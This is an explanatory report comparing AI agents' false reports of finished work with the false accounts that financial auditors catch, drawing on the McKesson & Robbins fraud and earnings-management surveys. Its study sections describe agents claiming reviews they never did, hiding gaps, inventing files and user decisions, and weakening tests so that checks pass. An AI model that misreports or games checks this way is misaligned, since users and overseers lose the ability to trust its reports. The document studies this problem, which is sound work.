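# AI agents that falsely report success, and how financial auditors catch false accounts

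## Agents' reports and financial audits: the background

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or calling other software, with little supervision. When it stops, it reports what it did and achieved. These reports are often wrong. In some, the agent says it finished work it never did, and in others it doesn't mention that something is missing. Financial auditors have dealt with a similar problem for about a century, because a company's managers write the accounts that owners and lenders use to judge them. An auditor is an accountant from outside the company who examines those accounts and gives an opinion on them.

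Researchers have only recently begun to ask how far auditors' methods carry over to agents. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) borrowed the conditions under which a practitioner may take on an assurance engagement, which is a professional check of a statement against fixed criteria. They applied these conditions to companies' statements about their agents, for example that a person approves every external email. They argue that nobody can check such a statement until it names the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. They left aside materiality (how large an error must be before it matters) and sampling, which determine how much checking is enough, and the auditor's independence, which determines whether anyone should believe the auditor.

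### How an agent works and what it leaves behind

A language model by itself only produces text. It can act through other software, called the harness. When a person types a request, the harness sends it to the model with a list of tools, which might read a file, run a command or change a booking. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details the tool needs. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model for the next step. This loop ends when the model replies with a closing message instead of naming another tool.

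Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude Code took about ten actions per request on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20 percent of those about how to do it.

People also don't approve every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns against 5 percent, so they were still paying attention, though they no longer followed each action. All these figures come from people at a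 keyboard using one company's product. When an agent runs with nobody present, the person who ordered the work presumably sees even less.

After an agent stops, a checker can compare its report with the transcript and the end state. The transcript records the agent's actions and what its tools returned. The end state is the condition of the files, database or other system after the agent has finished. Either may not match the report. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. Its last message may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the booking exists only if there is a reservation in the database.

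Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database had no record of either. A crash or a refusal would have alerted somebody, but this conversation looked settled, so neither the customer nor the airline had reason to suspect a problem, at least until the refund failed to arrive.

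Sometimes an agent's report is false even though the transcript contains real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to repair a program that kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and met the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the user objected, and found that the code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each block of instructions began with a comment. A checker who read the transcript for evidence of an edit would have found it, but it took a restart of the server to show that the edit had not worked.

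Yang and colleagues also point out that agents, as well as people, read these reports. Long projects run over several sessions, and an agent starting a new session depends on the records an earlier one left, so it may build on a false statement. Such statements are not rare. In tests by Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, agents that had skipped some of the files they were supposed to review hid this in about four in five of their reports.

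### Financial statements and what an auditor promises

Financial statements are the tables and notes in which a company reports what it owns and owes on a given date, and what it earned and spent and how much cash came in and went out over a period, usually a year. Managers prepare them under accounting rules, which determine, for instance, when a company can record a sale. Auditors need the rules too, because without them an auditor "would have no uniform standard" for judging the statements, as CAQ (2023) (the Center for Audit Quality, an association of US audit firms) recalled from an older standard. An AI agent's task seldom comes with such settled rules, and often the only standard is the sentence or two in which somebody asked for the work.

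Managers have to write the financial statements because nobody else knows the business well enough. But they cannot also vouch for the statements' accuracy, because shareholders use them to decide whether to keep the managers and what to pay them, and banks use them to decide whether to lend. A manager who has inflated the profit will declare the accounts true as readily as one who has not, so readers learn little from the declaration.

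The auditor's opinion is meant to fill that gap. Under *AS 1000* (2024), the general standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, managers remain responsible for the statements and the auditor is responsible for the opinion. The auditor must be independent of the company in fact and in appearance, and must not assume that the managers are either honest or dishonest. The auditor first plans the work and assesses where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, then gathers evidence. This second stage, called fieldwork, takes up much of the effort in most audits, according to *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of audit exercises for AI systems. Finally, the auditor reaches a conclusion and writes the opinion.

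The auditor offers reasonable assurance that the financial statements are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts show and what the accounting rules require, whether from error or fraud. It is material if it could change a reader's decision. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, short of certainty, and the PCAOB attaches no percentage to it.

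An auditor's opinion covers the financial statements "taken as a whole", so an auditor can approve accounts that contain errors if those errors are too small, individually and combined, to matter. An auditor who doesn't have enough evidence to support any opinion must decline to give one or withdraw from the audit.

### What the two cases share, and a difference

Agents' reports and company accounts are both written by whoever did the work, for readers who did not watch it. Those readers could check the work themselves, but they delegated it to avoid having to. Both kinds of report also tend to err on the favourable side. Managers have a clear motive, since their pay and position depend on the figures. The tendency is harder to explain in agents, but it has been observed. An engineer at Anthropic wrote in 2026 that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that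 it was mediocre. A separate agent used as a judge also tended to be generous, though the engineer found it much easier to make the judge sceptical. This is one developer's experience of building software and gives no rate, but it suggests that an agent's review of its own work is about as reliable as a manager's declaration about the accounts.

People use audit opinions and agents' reports differently. An audit opinion covers a full year's accounts and arrives after the year has ended. Its readers care mostly about totals, in which small errors are negligible or cancel out. People usually act on each agent's report individually, as soon as they read it. For example, a clerk reads that a refund has gone out and closes the case. If the refund has not gone out, the customer is still owed the money, even if nearly all the other refunds were sent.

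Discovering a false report late does less harm if someone can still undo the damage, which may often be possible. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent of agents' actions to be irreversible. But that figure covers only the agents' own actions, not what people or other agents then did because they believed the report.

### McKesson & Robbins

Auditors learned from the fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an old American drug company, that accounts can be badly wrong when the evidence for them comes from the people who wrote them. The company's president, Philip Musica, was using the name F. Donald Coster. Its balance sheet for the end of 1937 showed about $25.8 million owed by customers (accounts receivable) and about $44.3 million of goods in stock (inventory). According to the summary that the American Institute of Accountants (1939) sent to its members,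 about $9 million of the receivables and $10 million of the inventory did not exist. The missing assets made up more than a quarter of the two items combined.

The missing goods were crude drugs, which the company had supposedly bought from five Canadian suppliers, left in their care and sold abroad through an agency called W. W. Smith & Co. The suppliers, the agency and the finance house that supposedly collected the money were all dummy companies. The Institute's summary repeats the allegation that Coster worked with two brothers inside the company and another outside it, all under assumed names.

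The auditors spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. They compared the stock lists with the company's stock records, the prices with purchase invoices and trade journals, and the customers' balances with copies of invoices and shipping papers. Everything agreed because the papers had been forged to match. The auditors also had certificates of the quantities in stock, signed by company officials, and letters confirming them from the suppliers. The letters came by post straight to the auditors' offices, but they were forged too. The auditors did not write to the customers. They raised the idea, but the president asked them not to, and they thought it unnecessary because the accounts seemed to be in excellent condition and large payments had apparently come in after the end of the year.

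The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, uncovered the fraud, Time magazine reported in December 1938. Thompson noticed that the company's insurance did not cover the crude drugs. He took the credit reports on W. W. Smith to the firm that had supposedly issued them and learned that they were forged. The warehouses were only addresses, one of them a stenographer's. When the news came out, according to Time's *Price, Water-house Pays*, a man from the audit firm, Price, Waterhouse & Co., exclaimed that this was "the best-run department in the business".

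Within a year the profession had changed its rules. A statement of October 1939, which opens the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), made two steps part of every normal audit in which the sums were significant. Auditors were to attend the stock count and write directly to the customers who owed money, wherever these steps were "practicable and reasonable". Some auditors had already been doing this, usually as an extra arranged with the client.

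Visiting the warehouses would probably have been more useful against Coster than writing to the customers. Letters to the customers might have worked no better than the letters from the suppliers, because Coster had so many dummies in place to answer them. The warehouses did not exist, so a visit would have been harder to fake.

An agent that writes code, writes its own test for the code and then cites the test in its report has produced papers that agree with each other in much the same way, though it may not have planned any deception. Unlike Price, Waterhouse, someone checking an agent usually has a record that the agent did not write, because the harness logs each action as it happens.

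The American Institute of Accountants did not ask auditors to examine every transaction in detail. An auditor would have to do so to rule out all fraud, but the Institute called the cost prohibitive for most businesses. It wrote of the auditor, "In no sense is he an insurer or guarantor."

### An invented company with 10,000 reports

The same question of cost arises with agents. In an invented example, a company's agents file 10,000 reports of completed tasks in one month. The stated value of these tasks, meaning what the company would otherwise have paid a contractor for them, is $2,000,000, or an average of $200 per task. The tasks include corrections worth a few dollars and a few large jobs worth thousands. A full check of one report costs $30, which pays for a person to read the report, compare it with the transcript and inspect the end state.

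Checking all 10,000 monthly reports at $30 each would cost $300,000, or 15 percent of the value of the work. For tasks worth less than $30, checking would cost more than the work is worth. If the checker's time costs $60 an hour, each check takes half an hour and all of them take 5,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 31 people.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 reports are false and the tasks behind them are of average value. The company has then overstated the value of its month's work by $20,000, or 1 percent. The manager who decides whether to keep using the agents may well accept that, as a shareholder accepts small errors in accounts. But someone who relied on one of the false reports has lost the whole $200, and more if another agent has already built on the work.

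## What a false success report is and how often agents make one

An agent makes a false success report when it presents work as done but the transcript or the end state shows otherwise. A checker can identify one without knowing whether the agent meant to mislead, which the next section covers.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, put this definition into a formula. Suppose that g is the user's goal, R is the agent's report and τ is the transcript. A function Φ equals 1 if the agent appears to have met the goal and 0 if it does not, and a judge can work it out from either the report or the transcript. The report is a false success when

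Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Both sides can only be 0 or 1, so the inequality holds only when the agent succeeded according to the report but failed according to the transcript. If both sides are 0, the agent failed and admitted it.

The formula gives the whole report a single mark, which is sometimes too coarse. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending files had risen from 6 to 14, when the true total was 10. The agent did create the files, so its report was not a false success, despite the wrong count. Yang and colleagues count any false or unsupported claim, so their figures cover more than false success reports.

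### What the definition leaves out

Agents are honest about many of the tasks they fail. Some of the customer-service agents that Advani studied said they could not make a change, or transferred the customer to a person. The customer still had no refund, but knew it and could try something else.

Here, hallucination means a false statement about the world or about a document, such as a wrong date for a treaty. A checker needs outside knowledge or the document to catch it. Smyth and colleagues point out that when an agent misreports its own work, the evidence against the claim is already in the agent's tool records. Someone with the transcript can often catch the error without knowing much about the subject.

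An agent cheats on a test when it makes a check pass without fixing the problem the check was meant to catch, for example by deleting a failing test. An agent that tells the user about the deletion has still cheated but has reported truthfully, while one that reports only that all the tests now pass has also misled the user. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real programming sessions from August 2026, measured the two behaviours separately. Agents weakened or bypassed some check on their work in 14.7 percent of the public sessions, including cases where the agent was open about it.

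An agent can also reach the right result while breaking the rules. It might issue a refund that the customer was owed but skip an identity check that the airline requires. Cao and colleagues (2026) call this corrupt success, and Advani cites their finding that 27 to 78 percent of the successes on one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) involved a breach of procedure. Advani looked for false successes only among failed tasks, so the two groups do not overlap. But if the agent says it did the identity check, that statement is false, and a checker who looked only at the refund in the database would miss it.

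### Hard cases

An agent can falsely report success even when its work passes the tests. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a user asked an agent to add changes to a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program that awaits acceptance. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request had not changed. The agent could truthfully have reported that the tests passed, but not that it had finished the task.

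It is harder to judge whether a success report is false when the agent's code passes its tests but isn't good enough. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found that many changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, would not be accepted into the projects. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the maintainers' own tests on 38 percent of problems, but none of the changes that METR reviewed by hand could be merged as they stood. An agent that reports only that the tests pass has told the truth. If it reports that the code is ready to merge, whether that is true depends on the maintainers' standards, which may not appear in the transcript. It seems fair to call such a report false only if someone had told the agent those standards.

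The phrase "complete review" raises a similar problem. Smyth and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 mathematical proofs in a folder. The model had received some text from every file, but only 57 percent of the lines. The researchers count a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file appeared in a tool's output, so this run counted as touching every file. Most people would take "I read all 240" to mean more than that. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8 percent read less than half of the lines, so this lenient rule left some false claims of a complete reading out of the researchers' count.

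An agent may also claim to have verified something that it never checked but that could well be true. One agent in the Transluce study added a link to a web page and listed it under "Verified working", though the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. Even if the link did appear on the page, the report was false because the agent had not verified it. Transluce's researchers counted the case but called it a close decision, because the agent had good reason to expect the link to appear.

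In an omission, the agent says nothing false but doesn't disclose a gap in its work. GPT-5.6-terra was asked to decide whether a payments program was ready for release. It reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. A reader could easily assume that it had read them all. Omissions are counted separately from false success reports here, although they can do the same harm.

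The line between an omission and a false claim isn't always clear. Smyth and colleagues had an AI judge classify each of 774 incomplete reviews eight times. It gave the same answer every time for 705. For 43 of the other 69, its answers were split between an omission and an explicit false claim. Figures that combine the two are therefore more reliable than figures for either alone.

### OverclaimBench

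Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark, OverclaimBench, to test whether agents report honestly on long but feasible work. The agents had to review a collection of files, write a one-page brief and state how they had scoped the review. The researchers did not break the tools or tell the agents to hide anything.

The five scenarios were a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files), a decision on whether to release a payments program (221 files), a check of mathematical proofs (240 files) and a plan based on a software team's list of pending work (519 files). Each collection was small enough for the proprietary models to read at once. The researchers planted one to four defects in each, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off.

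They tested 12 models. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own software, and the four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code-review scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. A program used each transcript to list the files the agent had touched, and an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared this list with what the agent had told the user.

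Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9 percent). They claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs (52.8 percent) and did not mention the gap in another 213 (27.5 percent). They admitted that the review was incomplete in only 152. The reports were therefore misleading in 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews, with rates ranging from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

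In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs, missed all three planted errors and reported that it had read every proof in full. Claude Opus 5 gave an honest report in another run. It said that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line, and called a group of 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, so a reader who trusted the claim would have missed them too. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4 percent, and those that kept quiet about a gap missed 42 percent. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8 percent, but their readers at least knew that the review was partial. That figure is high partly because admissions were common in the proof scenario, where the errors were especially hard to spot. Differences in difficulty between scenarios could affect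 the other comparisons too, so they don't isolate the effect of unread files.

Agents usually had to read the right file to find a defect. They reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them, and 1.8 percent of the time when some or all of it had not. But agents could read a file without checking it properly. In a separate trial, the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. Some of the approving reports gave a corrected version of the faulty step and included a claim that the agent had checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognised a familiar proof and described that instead of the one in the file.

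To cover more files, an agent can often divide the reading among subagents, which report back to it. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half. Subagents reduced the share of incomplete reviews from 57 to 32.5 percent and raised the share of defects reported from 49.9 to 69.6 percent. But among incomplete reviews, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent.

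The researchers concluded that delegation did not make agents more honest. Misleading reviews still fell from 46 to 30.5 percent of all runs, so someone relying on the reports would have been better off. Explicit false claims became much rarer, while undisclosed gaps became slightly more common. One possible reason is that the main agent often has only its subagents' reports to go on. Smyth and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledged that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

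OverclaimBench's rates apply to demanding reviews, and Smyth and colleagues warn against extending them to all agents' work. They made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files partly because agents did not reliably misreport on simpler ones. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. There are only five scenarios, and running each one many times doesn't make up for that. But if agents behave better when they suspect a test, the rates in ordinary use could be higher than those measured.

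### Tasks that failed or could not succeed

Advani measured how often agents claimed success on tasks they had failed. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and a program compares the final state with the correct one. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 tasks. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message. A message that announced a completed action counted as a false success, and one that admitted failure or transferred the customer counted as an honest failure. A fifth of the messages fitted both descriptions or neither. Human labels matched the sorting for 91.5 percent of the 200 messages checked from the two clear groups.

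False successes made up 45 percent of the 393 failures in airline tasks and 47 percent of the 895 failures in retail tasks, but only 3 percent of the 442 failures in telecom tasks. In telecom, 79 percent of the failures were honest.

The contrast may arise because the simulated customer in the telecom tasks could also act and check the state independently, while only the agent could change the records in the airline and retail tasks. If an agent wrongly declared a phone repaired, the customer might immediately reply that it still didn't work. Advani offers this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only set of tasks with this arrangement and contained only 15 false successes. The telecom tasks also involved a different kind of work, which may explain the contrast instead.

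Advani found an even higher rate in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Agents record either "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their prose. They recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8 percent. These agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are all several generations old, so the figure doesn't show how often current agents do this. It also excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded no result.

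Guo and colleagues went further and made success impossible. They gave 11 models, also old by now, 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken file-reading tool or a request to download a document that did not exist. An honest agent would have reported the obstacle. When the file-reading tool was broken, the agents on average gave an answer without mentioning the problem in 62.5 percent of tasks. When the document did not exist, they did not mention the failed download in 60.7 percent of tasks, and in 45 percent they made up a file and saved it as if they had downloaded it.

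Some of this happened because many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room for an explanation. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell by 22 to 40 percentage points. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but the three models still concealed between a quarter and a half of the problems. Since no task could succeed, these rates describe what agents do when they are stuck, but don't show how often they get stuck in ordinary work.

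### Reports from real programming work

Three studies looked at what agents told real programmers, and all three used *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues' 2026 collection of about 6,000 sessions from open-source developers. Their results therefore overlap, and agreement between them is weak evidence about other kinds of users.

Yang and colleagues took a random sample of these sessions and compared 435 reports with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24 percent). Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The researchers counted minor errors and mistaken technical explanations as well as false claims of success. A typical report made several claims, so a report with one false claim may have been mostly accurate.

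*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined *SWE-chat* with a larger collection, for a total of 20,574 sessions. It used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did, and kept 16,118 of them. In 22.58 percent of these episodes, the agent had misreported the state of its own work. That figure is a share of complaints, not of sessions, and it excludes false reports that developers didn't notice or fixed without comment.

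The share of complaints that were about false reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026. Developers complained less often overall during that period, so false reports may have become a larger part of a shrinking problem. The rise is also uncertain, because when Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents built into code editors and agents run from a command line, the increase in each group was too small to rule out chance.

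Transluce used an AI judge, Claude Opus 5, to look for overselling, its term for any message that would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of the work. The judge considered every message to the user, not just the closing report, and counted a false claim even if the agent later corrected it. It found overselling in 34.7 percent of 4,788 public sessions and in 5.7 percent of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff.

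Severe overselling was much rarer, at 1.8 percent of the public sessions and 0.1 percent of Transluce's own. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. In one flagrant case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product, but its tool for asking questions was broken and all 16 questions came back unanswered. The agent invented the user's decisions, wrote them into a file for other agents to follow and presented them as settled. The confused user asked where the answers had come from.

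The gap between the public sessions and Transluce's own is large, and the study doesn't explain it. The staff may have set different tasks, used different models or given better instructions. The severe cases also passed an extra test, in which a second model argued that the behaviour was absent and then decided whether the verdict should stand. The milder cases didn't have to pass this test, so the 34.7 percent figure may include more cases that the judge flagged wrongly.

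### What developers publish

Developers publish some honesty results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company's guide to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6 percent of cases in one test, compared with 65.2 percent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews, so a good honesty score on one kind of task evidently doesn't carry over to every other kind.

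Newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false. Following such instructions is a different fault from misreporting work unprompted, and a model could improve on one while getting worse on the other.

In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags covered misaligned behaviour in general, so they don't measure how often either model makes false reports. In Fortune (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticised the Astra system card for giving hardly any detail about an internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

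A measured error rate is more precise when it is based on more questions. If a model gives two false answers to 40 questions, its measured error rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 17 percent. With 200 false answers to 4,000 questions, the measured rate is still 5 percent, but the plausible range narrows to about 4 to 6 percent.

### Why the rates differ so much

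Published rates of false success reports range from under 2 percent to about 80 percent, mainly because researchers used different denominators and counted different behaviour as false.

| Study | Rate | Out of | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | 774 incomplete reviews | False claim of a complete review, or an undisclosed gap |
| Advani, AppWorld (old models) | 75.8% | 1,879 failed runs with a recorded result | Agent recorded "success" |
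| Guo and colleagues (old models) | 62.5% | Impossible tasks with a broken file reader | Agent did not mention the failure |
| Advani, retail | 47% | 895 failed tasks | Closing message claimed success |
| Advani, airline | 45% | 393 failed tasks | Closing message claimed success |
| Advani, telecom | 3% | 442 failed tasks | Closing message claimed success |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | 435 reports | At least one false or unsupported claim |
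| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | 16,118 episodes with a complaint | Agent misreported its own work |
| Transluce, public sessions | 34.7% (severe: 1.8%) | 4,788 sessions | Any overselling |
| Transluce, own sessions | 5.7% (severe: 0.1%) | 3,627 sessions | Any overselling |

The rate can vary a lot with the denominator. The 622 misleading reviews in OverclaimBench were 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews but 54.6 percent of all reviews. The severity threshold matters even more. In Transluce's public sessions, overselling of any kind was about 19 times as common as severe overselling.

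The rate of false success also varies by task and model when the method stays the same. Advani used one method throughout tau2-bench and found rates of 47 percent in retail and 3 percent in telecom. Across the whole benchmark, the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

A rate among failures can be converted into a rate among all tasks:

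share of all tasks with a false success report = share of tasks that fail × share of failures reported as success

In retail, agents failed 22 percent of tasks and claimed success in 47 percent of those failures, so about 10 percent of all tasks ended in a false success report. In telecom, the share was about 0.4 percent. An agent can also produce fewer false reports by failing less often, even if it is no more honest about its failures, as Smyth and colleagues saw when they required subagents.

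Someone who reads that a task is done needs to know what share of such reports are false, and can't work that out from the 47 percent figure alone. In the retail tasks, agents succeeded 3,134 times and falsely reported success about 420 times. Leaving aside the ambiguous messages, and assuming every agent that succeeded said so, about 12 percent of the success reports were false.

The invented company with 10,000 reports a month assumed that 100 of them were false. The number would be about 1,000 if its agents did as badly as those in the retail tasks, or about 40 if they did as well as those in the telecom tasks. The company can't know which is closer until it checks some of its own reports.

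## Mistake, exaggeration and fraud: whether intent matters

US auditing rules treat a misstatement as fraud if it was intentional and as an error otherwise. Some choices fall between the two because the accounting rules permit them but managers may make them for the wrong reason. An auditor often can't tell from a figure alone which of the three produced it.

Suppose customers owe a company $10 million at year end. Some will never pay, so the managers must estimate the loss and deduct it from this year's profit. In past years the loss has been between 4 and 6 percent, and the best estimate this year is 5 percent, but the managers deduct only 4 percent. This is an honest error if a clerk left some overdue bills out of the calculation. It is an aggressive but permitted choice if the managers think this year's customers are unusually reliable and can defend the low end of the range. If they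 chose 4 percent because 5 percent would have left profit short of a target, it is earnings management, the use of accounting choices or business decisions to move reported profit towards a target. It is fraud if they know from a letter that a large customer has gone bankrupt and hide that letter from the auditor.

### Two ways to reach a profit target

The deduction for unpaid bills is an accrual, a part of reported profit that must be estimated because no cash was received or paid for it in the period. Suppose the company's profit before the deduction is $4.4 million and its target is $4 million. A 5 percent estimate takes off $500,000 and leaves $3.9 million. A 4 percent estimate takes off only $400,000, so the company meets its target with no more cash than before. If 5 percent of the bills do go unpaid, the managers have only moved part of the loss into the next year, when the company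 must deduct the other $100,000.

The managers could also reach $4 million by cancelling $100,000 of research planned for December. Accountants call this real earnings management because it changes what the company does, not just how it keeps its books. The accounts are accurate because the company did not spend the money, so the auditor has nothing to correct. The owners end up worse off if the research would have been worth more than it cost.

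Accountants don't agree on where earnings management begins. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which reviewed American auditing in 2000, found no single definition, according to *Earnings Management*. Becker (2003), summarising an article by the accounting researchers Patricia Dechow and Douglas Skinner, explains that most definitions depend on managers' intent, which nobody can measure. Two companies could therefore make the same accounting choice, and only one of them would be managing its earnings.

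Agents can overstate their work in both ways. An agent that calls a program "robust" after two quick tests has made a generous estimate, much like the managers' 4 percent. An agent that works only on the features its tests cover has done something closer to cutting research. It can truthfully report that every test passes, and a checker who compares the report with the transcript will find nothing wrong.

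### What finance chiefs admitted

Much of the evidence on why managers do this comes from asking them. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed senior finance executives at 401 companies, most of them in late 2003, and interviewed 20 more. They asked what a company might do, within the accounting rules, if it seemed likely near the end of a quarter to miss its profit target.

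| Action | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small loss of value | 55.3% |
| Record sales this quarter instead of next, if the rules allow either | 40.4% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | 27.9% |
| Change accounting assumptions, such as the allowance for unpaid bills | 7.9% |

Of the executives surveyed, 78 percent would also give up some of the company's long-term value to make its profits smoother. Another question described a company whose capital cost 12 percent a year and which could start a project that returned 16 percent and was as risky as the company itself. The executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent on average if the company would still meet analysts' profit forecast, but at 59 percent if the project would make the company miss it by ten cents a share.

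Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and they described what they might do, not what they had done. They answered soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when changing an accounting assumption would have been more embarrassing to admit than cutting a budget. One executive gave another reason for the pattern: auditors can question a company's accounting but can't easily challenge its ordinary business decisions. If that is right, managers still chased targets despite auditing, which had partly pushed them towards methods that auditors could not object to.

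The practice seems to have remained common. *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2012), a later survey of 169 finance chiefs, estimates that about 20 percent of companies manage their earnings.

### The fraud triangle

Auditors use a model called the fraud triangle to judge where fraud is likely. It grew out of the criminologist Donald Cressey's interviews with imprisoned embezzlers around 1950. According to the model, people tend to commit fraud when they are under pressure, have an opportunity and can justify the act to themselves. Auditors call this last condition rationalisation.

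The executives whom Graham and colleagues interviewed were talking about legal earnings management, but their answers illustrate all three conditions. One described the pressure as "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Accruals provide the opportunity, particularly in a growing company. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), an extended account of the survey, gives the example of a company whose profit would have grown by 15 percent. If correcting earlier optimistic estimates reduces that growth by 4 percentage points, the company can still report 11 percent, and outsiders don't see the correction. Several executives rationalised the practice by saying that "every company manages earnings". The economist Michael Jensen argued that the term "earnings management" helps people to excuse the practice, because managers who use it never have to think of what they do as lying.

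The triangle fits agents less well. An agent has no job to lose, although its training may have acted like pressure. It has plenty of opportunity when it writes the only report anyone reads. Rationalisation has no obvious counterpart, because nobody has shown that an agent needs to excuse a false statement to itself before making one. Opportunity is the most useful of the three for a checker, because it is the only one that an agent's users can readily change.

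### Why agents overstate their work

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a typical case to Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and repair. The agent reported that it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The report was false, but the record doesn't show why the agent wrote it. Researchers have suggested several explanations, and more than one may be true.

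One explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for work it accepts and 0 for work it rejects, and a false claim of success gets past it with probability p. An agent that can't do the task then earns p points on average by claiming success and nothing by admitting failure. If the grader also deducts c points for each false claim it catches, the average becomes

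p − (1 − p)c

If the grader misses 30 percent of false claims (p = 0.3), an honest admission scores better only if the penalty exceeds about 0.43 points.

OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for its o3 model, which sometimes falsely claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks. The company wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that models may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI trained a newer model, gpt-5-thinking, on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. The newer model deceived users in 17 percent of the programming tests, compared with 47 percent for o3. The rates were 11 percent and 61 percent when web-browsing tools were broken, and 9 percent and 87 percent when a question referred to a missing image. This suggests that rewards matter, but the two models also differed in other ways, so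 the results don't show how much of the improvement came from this training.

Halstead and Westover found that a smaller model, o3-mini, claimed to have run searches it had not run, and they proposed a more specific cause. During part of o3-mini's training, the grader saw the model's answer but not its reasoning. A model could therefore write in its reasoning that it was unable to search, claim in its answer that it had searched, and lose no points. Human graders can make a similar mistake. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that graders tended to prefer longer answers, which looked more thorough.

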